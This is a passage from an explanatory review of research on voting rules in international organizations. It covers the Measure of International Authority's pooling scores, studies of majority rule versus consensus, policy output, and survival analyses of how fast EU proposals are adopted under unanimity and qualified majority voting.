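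Miller and Vanberg acknowledge that their students could bargain only by rejecting proposals, whereas real legislators talk to each other, to lobbyists and to voters. They cite two experiments in which letting members talk increased the proposer's power.

Delay is also harmful by design in their games, because the pot shrinks. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, some three-member committees instead divide a budget of 24 that has an even chance of doubling to 48 if they don't agree in the first round. The expected budget after waiting is 36, so a committee that agrees at once may be giving up money. Governments that wait for better evidence can be in a similar position, and a low passage rate would then not be a sign of failure.

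## Measuring voting rules across organizations: the Measure of International Authority

In the laboratory, the experimenter assigns the voting rule, but governments choose their own when they found an organization, and the decisions they expect to make may influence the choice. Anyone comparing real organizations therefore needs to know which rules each one has and why.

The Measure of International Authority (MIA) is a dataset for such comparisons. *International authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2023) describes its fourth and current version, which scores 76 organizations for every year from 1950, or from their founding, to 2019. The organizations include the United Nations, the IMF, the EU, the International Whaling Commission and the commission that oversees shipping on the Rhine.

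The MIA scores delegation and pooling separately. Delegation is authority that states give to an independent body, such as a secretariat or a court. Pooling is authority that states exercise together, and its score depends mainly on how they vote. The two scores were only weakly correlated (0.14) in 2010, according to *From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017). For example, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets safety and pollution rules for shipping, decides by simple majority but gives its staff little power. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has a strong secretariat and a court that hears cases from private individuals, but its governments keep a veto over nearly everything except peacekeeping.

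### From treaty text to pooling score

*How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017) describes how coders score each organization. They answer 34 questions about it, which produce between 57 and 134 observations a year. They read treaties, protocols and rules of procedure, check their judgments against other literature, and flag scores where the evidence is thin or contradictory or where coders disagree. They consider only bodies with a formal role in decisions, so in the EU they code the Council of Ministers but not Coreper, its committee of ambassadors.

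The pooling score covers six decision areas: admitting members, suspending members, changing the founding treaty, setting the budget, dealing with members that don't pay, and making policy. Coders look at two stages in each area, the proposal and the final decision, and give each a value for the voting rule:

| Who decides, and how | Value |
|---|---|
| Individual member states | 0 |
| A body of states, by unanimity or consensus | 0.33 |
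| A written rule that applies automatically | 0.5 |
| A body of states, by supermajority | 0.66 |
| A body of states, by simple or absolute majority | 1 |

If several bodies of states can make proposals, the coders average the bodies' values. For the final decision they take the lowest value, because a member has the best chance of controlling the outcome in the body that is hardest to persuade. At the World Intellectual Property Organization, for example, the general conference approves constitutional changes by simple majority, but only after two older unions within the organization have each passed them by a three-quarters majority. This procedure counts as a supermajority under the lowest-value rule.

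The coders then reduce the values if members can avoid being bound by a decision. A decision on the budget or on policy keeps its full value if it binds members, three quarters if it binds them conditionally, and one quarter if it doesn't bind them. Ratification, meaning approval by each state at home, reduces the values for admission, treaty changes and policy. The multiplier is 0.75 if ratification by some members makes the decision binding on all, 0.5 if it binds only those that ratify, and 0.25 if every member must ratify. Both reductions can apply to the same policy. A simple majority vote on a conditionally binding policy that all members must ratify scores 1 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, which is less than the 0.33 for a binding decision by consensus.

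### A worked example

A hypothetical fisheries commission has an assembly of all members and a smaller council of states. Any member can propose admitting new members or changing the treaty. Treaty changes bind all members once two thirds of them ratify, and fishing limits are conditionally binding.

| Decision area | Proposal | Final decision | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members | any member: 0 | assembly, two thirds: 0.66 | 1 | 0.33 |
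| Suspension | council, simple majority: 1 | assembly, two thirds: 0.66 | none | 0.83 |
| Treaty changes | any member: 0 | assembly, two thirds: 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Budget | council, simple majority: 1 | assembly, consensus: 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Unpaid contributions | automatic loss of vote: 0.5 | automatic loss of vote: 0.5 | none | 0.50 |
| Policy (fishing limits) | council, simple majority: 1 | assembly, simple majority: 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

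Each area's score is the average of its two stages after the multiplier. The six areas average 0.55, which is high compared with the MIA's mean of 0.29 between 1950 and 2010. The maximum in that period was 0.73.

If the commission made all its decisions by consensus and nothing else changed, its score would fall to 0.28, even if it went on adopting the same fishing limits. Majority voting raises the pooling score by construction, so the high pooling scores of organizations with majority rule are not an empirical finding. Researchers can investigate which organizations adopt such rules, and whether those organizations decide more or faster.

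The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) is near the bottom of the scale. It takes every decision by consensus, its joint projects are not binding, and its conventions bind only the members that ratify them. By the method above, the final decision scores 0.33 × 0.25, or 0.08, for projects and 0.33 × 0.5, or 0.17, for conventions.

The scale gives every supermajority rule the same value, 0.66, whether the threshold is 60% or 90%, so it does not capture the differences that matter most for deadlock. In the coin-toss model, a 15-member body is about eight times as likely to pass a proposal if it needs ten votes as if it needs 12, yet both rules score 0.66. The six areas also count equally, so policy makes up only one sixth of the score. An organization that admits members by majority vote and makes policy by consensus can score the same as one that does the reverse, although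 the second would probably adopt policies more easily.

### Pooling across organizations and over time

Governments pool some kinds of decision far more readily than others. Hooghe and colleagues report these averages for all organizations and years from 1950 to 2010:

| Decision area | Mean pooling score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 0.439 | 0.330 |
| New members | 0.355 | 0.330 |
| Policy | 0.312 | 0.250 |
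| Unpaid contributions | 0.305 | 0.165 |
| Treaty changes | 0.209 | 0.165 |
| Suspension of members | 0.137 | 0 |

Scores are highest for budgets, which an organization needs to operate from day to day, and lowest for suspension and treaty changes, which affect national sovereignty most directly. A few organizations depart from this pattern, such as the IAEA, which can suspend a member if two thirds of its Board of Governors and two thirds of its General Conference agree.

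The organizations that pool the most authority tend to be global and have a specific task, such as the IMO, the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO and the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, have no national veto in any of the six areas.

Pooling has grown slowly. Among the 51 organizations that existed throughout the period, the average score was 0.29 in 1975, 0.30 in 1992 and 0.35 in 2010. Hooghe and colleagues compare the rise to a switch from consensus to supermajority for the final decision in two of the six areas. Such a switch adds 0.33 to the score for one of the two stages in each of those areas, which raises the overall score by 0.055.

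Over the whole period, 37 organizations increased their pooling, 12 reduced it and 27 didn't change. The largest increase was at OTIF, an intergovernmental organization for international rail transport, which rose from 0.04 in 1950 to 0.54 in 2010. But most of the change happened at low and middle levels of pooling. Organizations with high scores mostly had them from the beginning, so their scores reflect their founders' choices more than later reforms.

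### Counting organizations by their main rule

The MIA covers relatively few organizations in great detail. *Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton 2015) covers 266 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005 and records one rule for each, the one its highest body used for ordinary policy decisions when the organization was founded. It classifies 44% as majority rule, which includes supermajorities, 18% as weighted voting and 35% as unanimity or consensus. The remaining nine organizations had no stated rule. Half of the organizations had fewer than ten founding members, so the global bodies that dominate public discussion are unusual.

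Blake and Payton then estimated how an organization's characteristics affect the chance that it has each rule. An organization with five founding members and none of the special features discussed below has about a 50% chance of unanimity. With 15 founders, the chance is about 25%. With more than 40, it is close to zero, and the chance of majority rule exceeds 90%.

An organization's subject also affects its voting rule. A focus on international security raises the chance of unanimity by 48 percentage points. Banks and funds are 76 points more likely to use weighted voting, and commodity organizations, such as oil producers' groups, are 30 points more likely to. Blake and Payton explain this by which states an organization needs as members. A development bank, for example, needs rich members' money, and those members can refuse to join unless they get more votes.

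Such bargaining also worked in the other direction at the International Bauxite Association. Its founders accepted unanimity because Australia, the only developed country among them, feared the others would outvote it.

Blake and Payton found no voting rules for 68 of the 334 organizations that met their definition, so their data probably overrepresent economic organizations and those with a major power among their founders. Using a single rule per organization also leaves out much of what the MIA records, since many organizations use different rules for different decisions.

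They also count consensus as unanimity, which *What Consensus?* (Gould 2016) criticizes. This unpublished draft examines 219 organizations and codes the two separately. Consensus is the main procedure in 27% of the organizations founded between 1945 and 1989 and in 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Formal unanimity has become rare. Of the 43 organizations founded in the 2000s, 63% use consensus and only 7% have unanimity as their default rule. Gould's categories overlap because some organizations combine consensus with a voting rule.

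The meaning of consensus also varies among organizations. In the Organization of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation, one member's objection blocks it. The International Renewable Energy Agency can treat consensus as achieved even if one or two members object. On the IMF's Executive Board, the chair looks for a position whose supporters have enough votes to win a vote if one were held. A proposal with a single determined opponent would fail in the first organization and could pass in the other two. A scale that gives consensus the same value as unanimity does not capture this difference.

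Gould's result may differ from the MIA, in which pooling has risen since the early 1990s, because the two cover different sets of organizations. The MIA's trend follows 51 organizations that already existed in 1975, while much of the growth in consensus comes from newly founded ones. Older organizations may have moved gradually toward majority voting while governments founded new ones without it.

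Written rules are also an incomplete guide to practice. Payton (2010) asks why states sometimes set up both a voting rule and a consensus procedure in the same organization. Coders who work from formal documents would record the voting rule even where members rarely use it. The MIA score therefore shows what a majority is entitled to do, which a government may consider when deciding whether to object.

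### Which organizations adopt majority rule

Hooghe and Marks (2014) investigated this question in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, using data on 72 organizations in 2010. They used an earlier pooling formula, which counts only the final decision and gives unanimity the lowest score. They found that the number of members and the range of policies an organization handles matter most.

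Organizations with more members pool more authority. Those with three to six members typically require unanimity in all six decision areas, while those with a global membership typically allow decisions without it in at least two or three. Each additional veto makes deadlock more likely, so members of a large organization have more reason to give up their vetoes.

Organizations that handle a wider range of policies pool less authority. A typical organization with one task departs from unanimity in three or four areas, while one that handles 20 policies does so in only one. Hooghe and Marks argue that governments fear losing a vote on a subject their own voters care about, and that a broad organization is more likely to deal with such a subject.

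Margaret Thatcher's government weighed this risk against the risk of deadlock before the Single European Act of 1986 extended majority voting. Its study found that majority voting posed the greatest danger to Britain in social and environmental policy. The study still recommended accepting it, because vetoes on market reform were a bigger threat.

The IMF and the World Bank are apparent exceptions, since they decide by weighted majority even though their lending decisions can bring down governments. Hooghe and Marks point out that the consequences fall mainly on borrowing countries, while the countries with most of the votes are largely unaffected. Governments seem to accept majority voting more easily when the decisions will mostly bind other countries.

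The statistical evidence for an effect of membership size is stronger than for an effect of policy range. The coefficient for size is more than four times its standard error. The coefficient for range is about twice its standard error, and it becomes weaker if Hooghe and Marks leave weighted voting out of the model. Large organizations also tend to have narrow tasks, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

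Majority voting could also lead to a large membership, because an organization that already decides by majority can admit new members without much risk of deadlock. Hooghe and Marks therefore repeated the analysis with each organization's characteristics at its founding, or in 1950 if it was founded earlier, and got the same pattern. This makes it less likely that later growth explains the result, but it doesn't rule out that founders who wanted majority voting also invited many states from the start.

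Whether the members are democracies appears to matter little for pooling. Hooghe and Marks found no effect of democracy on pooling, and Blake and Payton found none on the choice between their three types of rule. Many scholars had expected democracies to give up more control, because they can make more credible promises and are used to following binding rules. The contrast between the EU and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, whose members are mostly autocracies, seems to confirm this, but Tallberg and Vikberg (2024), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, note that empirical studies have found limited support for it.

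Gould did find that organizations with more democratic founders are more likely to use consensus. Polity scores rate how democratic a government is, from −10 to 10. When the founders' average rises from −1 to 9, the estimated chance that the organization uses consensus rises from 39% to 62%, with other characteristics held at their averages. Gould suggests that elected politicians like consensus because it leaves no public record of who voted for what, which lets them make compromises that would be unpopular at home. The data can't establish that this is the motive. Studies that treat consensus as unanimity could have missed this link between democracy and consensus.

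### Why the choice of rule complicates comparisons

If governments adopt majority voting mainly where they expect little conflict, organizations with majority rule would decide easily under any rule. OTIF fits this description. Its pooling score is much higher than its membership and range of policies would predict. Hooghe and Marks attribute this to its task of coordinating technical standards for trains that cross borders. Every member loses if the standards differ, and a member loses little by being outvoted on one of them.

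But majority rule is also common in large organizations, where agreement is harder. In those cases, a simple comparison could make the rule look less useful than it is. Four invented organizations show both errors:

| Organization | Decisions a year under majority rule | Decisions a year under unanimity | Rule its founders chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 12 | 11 | majority |
| Political | 5 | 4 | unanimity |
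| Large | 6 | 1 | majority |
| Small | 9 | 8 | unanimity |

A researcher can observe each organization's decisions only under the rule it actually has. Comparing the technical organization (12 decisions) with the political one (4) suggests that majority rule adds eight decisions a year, although it adds only one in either organization. Comparing the large organization (6) with the small one (8) suggests that majority rule reduces output by two decisions a year, although it adds five in the large organization and one in the small one.

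A regression of output on pooling can reduce the problem by comparing organizations of similar size and policy range, but it can adjust only for characteristics that researchers can measure. The most important one may be how much the members agree. Hooghe and Marks tested whether agreement affects pooling and found no effect, but the only published measure that covered their organizations was how similarly states vote at the United Nations, which is weak evidence of whether they agree on fish quotas or railway standards. They concluded that a proper test would require better data.

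Another approach is to follow the same organization before and after it changes its rule, which holds its task constant. But the 27 organizations in the MIA whose pooling score never changed provide no such comparison, and those with the highest scores provide few. Governments may also reform a rule because it has stopped working. For example, as more states joined the IMO, it became harder to get two thirds of them to ratify a new rule, so in 1972 the organization began to presume that a member had ratified unless it objected within a set time. If reforms tend to follow unusually slow periods, some of the later improvement might have happened without them.

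## Majority rule and the policy output of thirty organizations

Governments seldom change an organization's voting rule, but over several decades they have done so often enough for researchers to compare output before and after. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) did this in *Decision-making in international organizations* for 30 organizations between 1980 and 2011. Fifteen are global and 15 regional, and half of the 30 have a single task while the rest have a broad mandate. The researchers collected the decisions of each organization's main body in which governments meet, such as the EU Council or, for the UN, the Security Council. When a body published only a summary of each meeting, they split the summaries into separate decisions.

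### Growth instead of counts

The EU Council takes several hundred decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. Much of this difference comes from the breadth of their mandates, so Sommerer and colleagues compare each organization with its own past rather than comparing raw counts. Their short-term index divides a year's output by the average of the previous three years, and their long-term index by the average of all earlier years. On both indexes, a score of 1 means that output equals the earlier average.

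Take an invented body that makes 20 decisions a year for ten years and 30 a year after a reform:

| Year | Decisions | Short-term index | Long-term index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 30 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 12 | 30 | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| 13 | 30 | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| 14 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.34 |

The short-term index returns to 1 after three years, even though the body still makes more decisions than it used to. The long-term index stays above 1 for much longer, so it better shows the lasting effect of a new rule. The African Union followed this pattern after it replaced the Organization of African Unity in 2002. Its output grew for several years and then levelled off. The short-term index stopped showing high performance, while the long-term index kept rising.

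The real indices use the logarithm of the counts so that extreme years don't dominate. The article's description suggests a ratio of logarithms, and on that reading the jump from 20 to 30 decisions scores about 1.14 instead of 1.50. A rise from 6 decisions to about 8 in a quiet organization would get the same score, as would a rise from 400 to about 925 in a busy one. A given score therefore means a much bigger percentage change in a busy organization than in a quiet one.

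### The size of the effect

Sommerer and colleagues measure majority voting with the MIA's pooling score. Their regression covers 579 organization-years. Organization effects remove lasting differences between organizations, and year effects remove shocks common to all of them, such as the 2009 economic crisis. The regression also adjusts for 11 other characteristics, including number of members, range of policies, staff size and how similarly the members vote at the UN.

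Organizations that pool more have a higher long-term index. An increase in pooling from the first quartile (0.12) to the third (0.37) goes with a rise of 0.14 in the index. For a body that usually takes 20 decisions a year, that means about 30. Given the standard error, the rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.26, which means 21 to 43 decisions. The estimate for the short-term index is also positive but smaller than its standard error.

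A rise of 0.25 in pooling is far larger than most real reforms produce. Even an organization that moved its final decisions from consensus to a supermajority in all six areas would raise its pooling score by at most 0.165. The average rise among long-standing organizations between 1975 and 2010 was 0.06, which is associated with an increase of about 0.03 in the index, or two extra decisions a year for the 20-decision body.

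Sommerer and colleagues illustrate the result with the Lisbon Treaty, which extended majority voting in the EU from December 2009 and raised the EU's pooling score from 0.22 to 0.27. They report a predicted rise of 0.05 in the long-term index and an actual rise of 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, which corresponds to about 120 more decisions.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks. The main coefficient, 0.561, implies a rise of only about 0.03 for a reform of this size, so other changes in the EU may account for part of the prediction. The series also fluctuates too much for a single year's change to be strong evidence. The longer record fits the theory less well. *Introducing the Intergovernmental Policy Output Dataset (IPOD)*, a later paper by the same four researchers (Lundgren, Squatrito and colleagues, 2023), shows that the EU adopted more acts a year in the 1980s than in the 1990s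 and early 2000s, although it used majority voting much less in the 1980s. Output began to recover in the later 2000s, so part of the rise may predate the treaty.

### What weakens the finding

The short-term effect of more majority voting depends on how much pooling an organization already had. By the published coefficients, a reform that adds 0.1 to the pooling score lowers the short-term index by about 0.11 if it brings the organization to 0.2, but raises the index by about 0.15 if it brings the organization to 0.6. These figures leave out the small and statistically insignificant effect of the pooling level itself. The estimated immediate effect changes from negative to positive at a score of about 0.36, which is close to the third quartile, so it is negative for most of the organizations in the sample.

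Sommerer and colleagues cite the Arab Maghreb Union's 1991 reform as an example of the fall and the African Union's 2004 reform as an example of the rise. Both coefficients are only about twice their standard errors. If the fall is real, it may be because governments used to consensus need time before they are willing to outvote each other, or because governments reform organizations whose output is already falling.

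The long-term effect also depends on which controls the regression includes. Without year effects, it stays positive but loses statistical significance. It also loses significance without organization effects, which is not surprising, because the regression then partly compares different organizations with each other. That brings back the problem that governments choose majority rule for some kinds of organization and not for others. The sensitivity to year effects is harder to dismiss, because it means the finding depends on how well the model separates the effect of pooling from changes over time that affected all organizations.

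Neither set of effects removes a trend specific to one organization. An organization that becomes more ambitious over 30 years may hold more meetings, take on more subjects and adopt majority voting, and its output would then grow with its pooling score even if the voting rule made no difference. The African Union's output rose from an average of 13 decisions a year in the 1980s to 80 in the 2010s, but the 2002 reform replaced the whole organization. Over two thirds of the reforms in the data changed more than one of the three features that Sommerer and colleagues study (pooling, delegation and access for non-state actors), and more than half changed all three, so few cases show the effect of voting rules alone.

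When the model allows the effect of pooling to vary with delegation, the pooling coefficient falls from 0.561 to −0.108, with a standard error of 0.507. That coefficient now describes only an organization with no delegation. The estimated effect rises with delegation, to about 0.13 at the first quartile and 0.63 at the third. Sommerer and colleagues had expected majority voting to help most where delegation is low, since a strong secretariat or parliament adds another party whose agreement may be needed. The interaction is too imprecise to support either pattern. As an example of pooling without delegation, they cite the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, whose output declined after a 2007 reform gave it more pooling than it had at the turn of the millennium but almost no delegation.

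### Delegation and access for non-state actors

Delegation is associated with lower output, contrary to what Sommerer and colleagues expected. Increasing delegation from the first quartile (0.08) to the third (0.25) lowers the short-term index from 1.14 to 1.02. They calculate that this would have meant four resolutions instead of six for the whaling commission in 1991. They suggest this is because governments spend time and money supervising independent bodies, which may also pursue their own aims.

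A less worrying explanation is that a secretariat takes over decisions that ministers used to make, so the ministers' output falls but the organization as a whole may decide just as much. Sommerer and colleagues checked this by splitting delegation into its parts. Delegating final decisions had no significant effect, which counts against the explanation. The fall in the short-term index came from delegated agenda-setting, and the fall in the long-term index from delegated dispute settlement. But they also raise the possibility that ministers leave difficult questions to a court, and the result for dispute settlement is compatible with that. As an exception to the negative effect, organizations that started with almost no delegation, such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, decided more once they began to build up an administration.

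The third feature is access, meaning the formal right of scientific experts, businesses and campaign groups to attend meetings, speak or, occasionally, vote. Access has no significant effect on its own, but it matters in combination with pooling. Moving from the first quartile of access (0.17) to the third (0.74) lowers the long-term index by 0.17 in organizations with the least pooling and raises it by 0.24 in those with the most. Sommerer and colleagues explain that outsiders bring information and support, but a single government with a veto can block their contributions. When the Andean Community opened to outsiders in 1997, its output fell, and it recovered only after the members expanded majority voting in 2000.

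In the same estimates, the link between voting rules and output depends on access. A rise in pooling from 0.12 to 0.37 goes with an increase of about 0.06 in the long-term index at the first quartile of access and about 0.22 at the third. The interaction between pooling and access is significant for both indices, so it is better supported than the effect of pooling alone. The estimated effect of delegation on output is also less negative in organizations with more access, but it becomes positive only when access is very high.

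### What a count of decisions captures

All these results rest on the assumption that growing output means an organization is working smoothly. Sommerer and colleagues acknowledge that a body could put the same content into fewer decisions, or pass more of them to look productive. They defend the assumption by pointing out that the Security Council's output grew in the 1990s, when the great powers vetoed less, and that the WTO's fell as its members failed to agree in the Doha Round of trade talks. Both cases fit the assumption, but neither organization had changed its voting rule, so they also show how much output depends on whether members agree.

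The indices leave out proposals that failed. Suppose a body receives 25 proposals a year and adopts 20. After it switches to majority voting, it receives 60 and adopts 30. Its output has risen by half, while its adoption rate has fallen from 80% to 50%. The reform may have worked by encouraging governments to submit texts that they would once have considered hopeless, or there may be more problems to deal with, and the number of adopted decisions would be the same in either case.

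The indices also ignore how important each decision is. The newer dataset, IPOD, covers 36,987 acts that 13 organizations with broad mandates adopted between 1980 and 2015. Research assistants read each act and recorded its topic, its function, whether it is legally binding and whom it addresses. When three of them coded the same random sample, they agreed 81% of the time on average. A count of decisions would give the same weight to three very different IPOD entries: the Security Council's 1994 arms embargo against Rwanda, its 2011 statement welcoming the news that Osama bin Laden could no longer commit acts of terrorism, and a southern African organization's decision to pay for its own headquarters.

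On average, 47% of an organization's acts are declarations, which state a common position, and in most organizations about a fifth deal with internal administration. Binding acts fell from more than 80% of the total in the 1980s to 52% from 2000 on, while acts on the organizations' own governance grew from under 10% in the late 1980s to well over 20% in the 2010s. Much of the growth that Sommerer and colleagues try to explain could therefore consist of declarations and administrative acts. Their model adjusts for the share of binding decisions, but it doesn't estimate whether pooling increases the number of binding decisions. IPOD's data could be used to test this for the 13 organizations it covers.

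The pooling score doesn't match the count well either, because a new rule for admitting members or a switch to binding decisions raises the score without changing the voting rule for most of the decisions counted.

Counting decisions is least informative for a body that repeatedly faces the same big question. If governments voted once a year on whether to extend a ban, they would make about one important decision a year under any rule that let them decide at all. Which way they decided and how often they failed to reach a decision would matter more.

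### Stable agendas and sudden shifts

Lundgren and colleagues also used IPOD to study how organizations divide their attention between topics. In theory, a body that finds it hard to decide will neglect a new problem for years and then react all at once, while a body that decides easily will adjust a little every year. They ranked the 13 organizations by pooling, by number of members, and by how much members differ in wealth, size, political system and culture, then added the three ranks to get an index of "institutional friction". Organizations with more friction did change their agendas more abruptly (correlation 0.73).

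This correlation cannot isolate the effect of majority voting, because it covers only 13 organizations and voting rules are one of three components of the pooling score. Some organizations also do not fit the pattern. The EU's agenda changes more abruptly than that of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), although the EU pools far more authority. The EU's larger membership may be the reason. The sample also leaves out single-task organizations, which include many of those with the most majority voting. Lundgren and colleagues chose broad organizations because governments turn to them for general policy. The average pooling score in their sample is 0.31, compared with 0.23 for all broad organizations in the MIA.

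### Rules on paper and rules in practice

Sommerer and colleagues study formal rules, which they note governments sometimes ignore. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Lall examined how far practice diverges from the rules in 53 organizations, most of them in fields such as development, public health and humanitarian aid. He studied performance rather than output, using ratings by the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments. These mostly assessed whether organizations achieve their goals, spend money well and respond to the people they deal with.

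Lall attributes good performance to autonomy from member states, which he scored on six points. Three concern the staff's right to propose policies, draft the budget and set the agenda, and two concern income from sources other than governments. The sixth is the voting rule, which scores 1 for majority voting, 0.5 for a supermajority and 0 for unanimity. He scored each organization once from its written rules and once from its actual practice, using its accounts and a survey of the organizations' heads. The two scores correlate only weakly (0.35), and in almost four fifths of the organizations they differ by a point or more after rounding.

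An extra point of autonomy in practice goes with a performance rating 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. An extra point of autonomy on paper goes with a rating 0.02 higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lall doesn't test the voting rule separately, so we can't tell from his result whether majority voting improves performance, either on paper or in practice. Autonomy may also be a result of good performance, if governments leave successful organizations alone. Lall tried to rule this out with a statistical method that uses only the part of autonomy explained by how technical an organization's work is. The result held, but the method assumes that technical work doesn't improve ratings in any other way, and he concedes that he can't verify this.

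Lall's findings don't contradict those of Sommerer and colleagues. He compares different organizations at one time, and the effect of pooling in their study also loses statistical significance when they drop the organization effects. His work suggests reading their estimate as the effect of changing the written rule, whether or not governments then use it. If many continue to decide by consensus, the effect of actually voting could be larger.

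The constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) provides for majority votes on most questions and two-thirds votes on a few, including the size of the budget, but its members almost always decide by consensus, even on the budget. Lall describes how the rich food-exporting countries, above all the United States, blocked proposals for a world food reserve in the organization's early years. Decolonization later gave developing countries more influence, and they demanded more field programmes and food aid. From 1980 the rich members responded by cutting, delaying or withholding their contributions and sometimes threatening to leave. The written majority rule did not make the countries that paid most of the budget accept what the others wanted.

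The rules of the World Food Programme (WFP), which delivers food aid, look less favourable to majority voting. Its board should decide unanimously and vote only if it can't reach consensus. But its members do vote, often on politically sensitive matters. The WFP had the eighth-highest average rating among 50 organizations, while the FAO had the fifth-lowest. Lall attributes the difference mainly to the WFP's technical work and to its roughly 1,250 partner NGOs, some of which lobby governments on its behalf, so its voting practice explains at most a small part of the difference.

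The possibility of a vote still affected some decisions. During the Cold War, WFP staff proposed projects in Cuba, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and Vietnam, all allies of the Soviet Union. The United States, historically the largest donor, opposed them informally. According to Lall, in most of these cases it did not block consensus on the board because it expected to lose a majority vote.

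## Majority voting and the speed of European Union legislation

EU records show how long members took over each decision and which proposals they never adopted, neither of which appears in an annual count of decisions. Researchers have used these records to compare how long proposals remain pending under unanimity and under qualified majority voting (QMV). Most find that proposals pass faster under QMV, but their estimates range from a nearly fivefold difference to none.

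### Proposals that are still pending

Every such study has to stop collecting data on some date, when the Council has not yet decided on some of the proposals. Suppose a researcher has five proposals, all subject to unanimity:

| Proposal | Months since the proposal, or until adoption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | adopted |
| B | 5 | adopted |
| C | 8 | pending |
| D | 10 | adopted |
| E | 30 | pending |

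The three adopted proposals took six months on average. The average for all five is longer, because C has already waited eight months and E 30. Treating C and E as if ministers had adopted them on the last day of the study gives an average of 11.2 months, which is still too short because both will wait longer. Statisticians call C and E censored, meaning that the researcher knows only the minimum length of their wait.

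Survival analysis uses that minimum by counting, at each adoption, only the proposals that have waited at least as long as the adopted one. A passes at three months, which removes one of five proposals and leaves 80% pending. B passes at five months, which removes one of the remaining four and leaves three quarters of the 80%, or 60%. C is not counted after eight months because the researcher has no later information about it. When D passes at ten months, only D and E are still counted, so half of the 60%, or 30%, remain pending. The estimated median wait is ten months, when the share still pending first falls below one half. The median for the three adopted proposals alone is only five months.

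Leaving out pending proposals can also hide the effect of a voting rule. Suppose five similar proposals under QMV passed after 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 months. They too took six months on average, so an ordinary regression on adopted laws, which leaves out the proposals that unanimity delayed most, would show no difference between the rules. But all five passed, and their median wait was five months, half as long as under unanimity.

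The method assumes that a censored proposal had the same chance of adoption as others that had waited as long. This is reasonable for C, which is pending only because it is recent, but less so for proposals that the Commission withdraws because the Council is deadlocked. Some pending proposals have also in practice been abandoned, since the Council can shelve a text by doing nothing.

### A fivefold difference

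Schulz and König applied survival analysis to the 5,183 usable proposals for binding EU law that the Commission made between 1984 and 1994. By the end of 1995, the Council had decided on 71.5% of them. The median wait was 156 days, but 14.5% of the decided proposals took a year or more. The Council took 3,626 days, almost ten years, to decide on a 1984 proposal to harmonize exemptions from value-added tax.

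They first compared hazard rates, the chance that a pending proposal passes in the next short interval. Proposals under qualified majority voting had a much higher hazard rate than those under unanimity for the first 300 days, after which the two rates were about equal.

The comparison after 300 days is between different kinds of proposal, so it does not show that the voting rule stops mattering at that point. Proposals still pending under QMV are probably the most contentious, since the others have already passed. Those still pending under unanimity also include texts that only one or two governments oppose.

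These raw rates don't account for subject, type of law or the European Parliament's role, so Schulz and König also estimated a model that does. In this log-logistic model, the share of proposals still pending after *t* days is 1/(1 + (*at*)ᵇ), where *a* depends on the proposal's characteristics and *b* sets the shape of the curve. Half of the proposals have passed when *t* = 1/*a*, so halving *a* doubles the median wait. The hazard rate is *b*/*t* multiplied by (*at*)ᵇ/(1 + (*at*)ᵇ). As *t* grows, this last fraction approaches 1 whatever the value of *a*, so the rates under the two rules converge.

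| Change in the proposal | Increase in time to decision |
|---|---|
| From QMV to unanimity | 383% |
| From no formal role for Parliament to a formal role | 286% |
| From the internal market to a subject outside the EU's core | 195% |
| From a regulation or decision to a directive | 81% |
| From trade to a subject outside the EU's core | 73% |

Directives take longer partly because each state has to write them into its own law, whereas regulations and decisions apply directly. The first row means that a proposal takes about 4.8 times as long under unanimity as under QMV, with a plausible range of 3.9 to 5.9 given the standard error. Under the published coefficients, a trade regulation proposed in 1984 without a formal role for Parliament has a median wait of about 135 days under QMV and about 650 under unanimity.

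### The dispute over directives

Sloot and Verschuren found in 1990 that the voting rule made no difference to the speed of legislation. According to Schulz and König, the study used ordinary regression on proposals from five years between 1975 and 1986, left out those still pending, and didn't adjust for policy area. Schulz and König suggest that leaving out the pending proposals may explain the null result, as in the invented example above.

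*In the Shadow of the Vote* (Golub, 1999) examines only directives, because Golub considered them the most important and contentious EU laws. His data cover 1,262 proposals from 1974 to 1995. By the end of 1996, the Council had adopted 1,006 of them, 135 were pending and the Commission had withdrawn 121. His regressions cover 1,141 proposals, the sum of the adopted and pending ones, so they apparently omit the withdrawn ones. If deadlock under unanimity caused many of the withdrawals, the results understate the benefit of qualified majority voting.

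Golub found that from 1974 to 1979, often described as a period of paralysis, proposals under QMV took 74% less time than those under unanimity. The advantage shrank to 13% for later proposals, which he attributes to the arrival of Margaret Thatcher as British prime minister in 1979 and her confrontational style. After the Maastricht Treaty took effect in 1993, waits under QMV rose by a further 91%, and Golub suggests that a "veto culture" had emerged in the Council.

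The evidence for this explanation is weak. One extreme government should slow decisions mainly under unanimity, since the others can outvote it under QMV. But Golub estimates that after 1979 waits rose by 38% under unanimity and by 362% under QMV. His variable marks only the date, so it also captures anything else that changed around 1979. The evidence for a veto culture is weaker still, because the estimate is significant only at the 10% level in one of his three models and is not significant in the other two.

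Golub also raised a technical problem with an unpublished early version of Schulz and König's work. Treaty reforms changed the voting rule for some proposals while they were pending. Suppose the Commission made a proposal under unanimity in 1985, QMV replaced unanimity in 1987, and the Council adopted it in 1988. Counting it as a unanimity case makes unanimity look faster than it was, and counting it as a QMV case makes QMV look slower. Either error would shrink the measured gap between the two rules, so correcting it would not obviously undermine Schulz and König's result. Golub avoided the problem by dividing his data into three periods and treating proposals still pending when a new treaty took effect as censored at that point.

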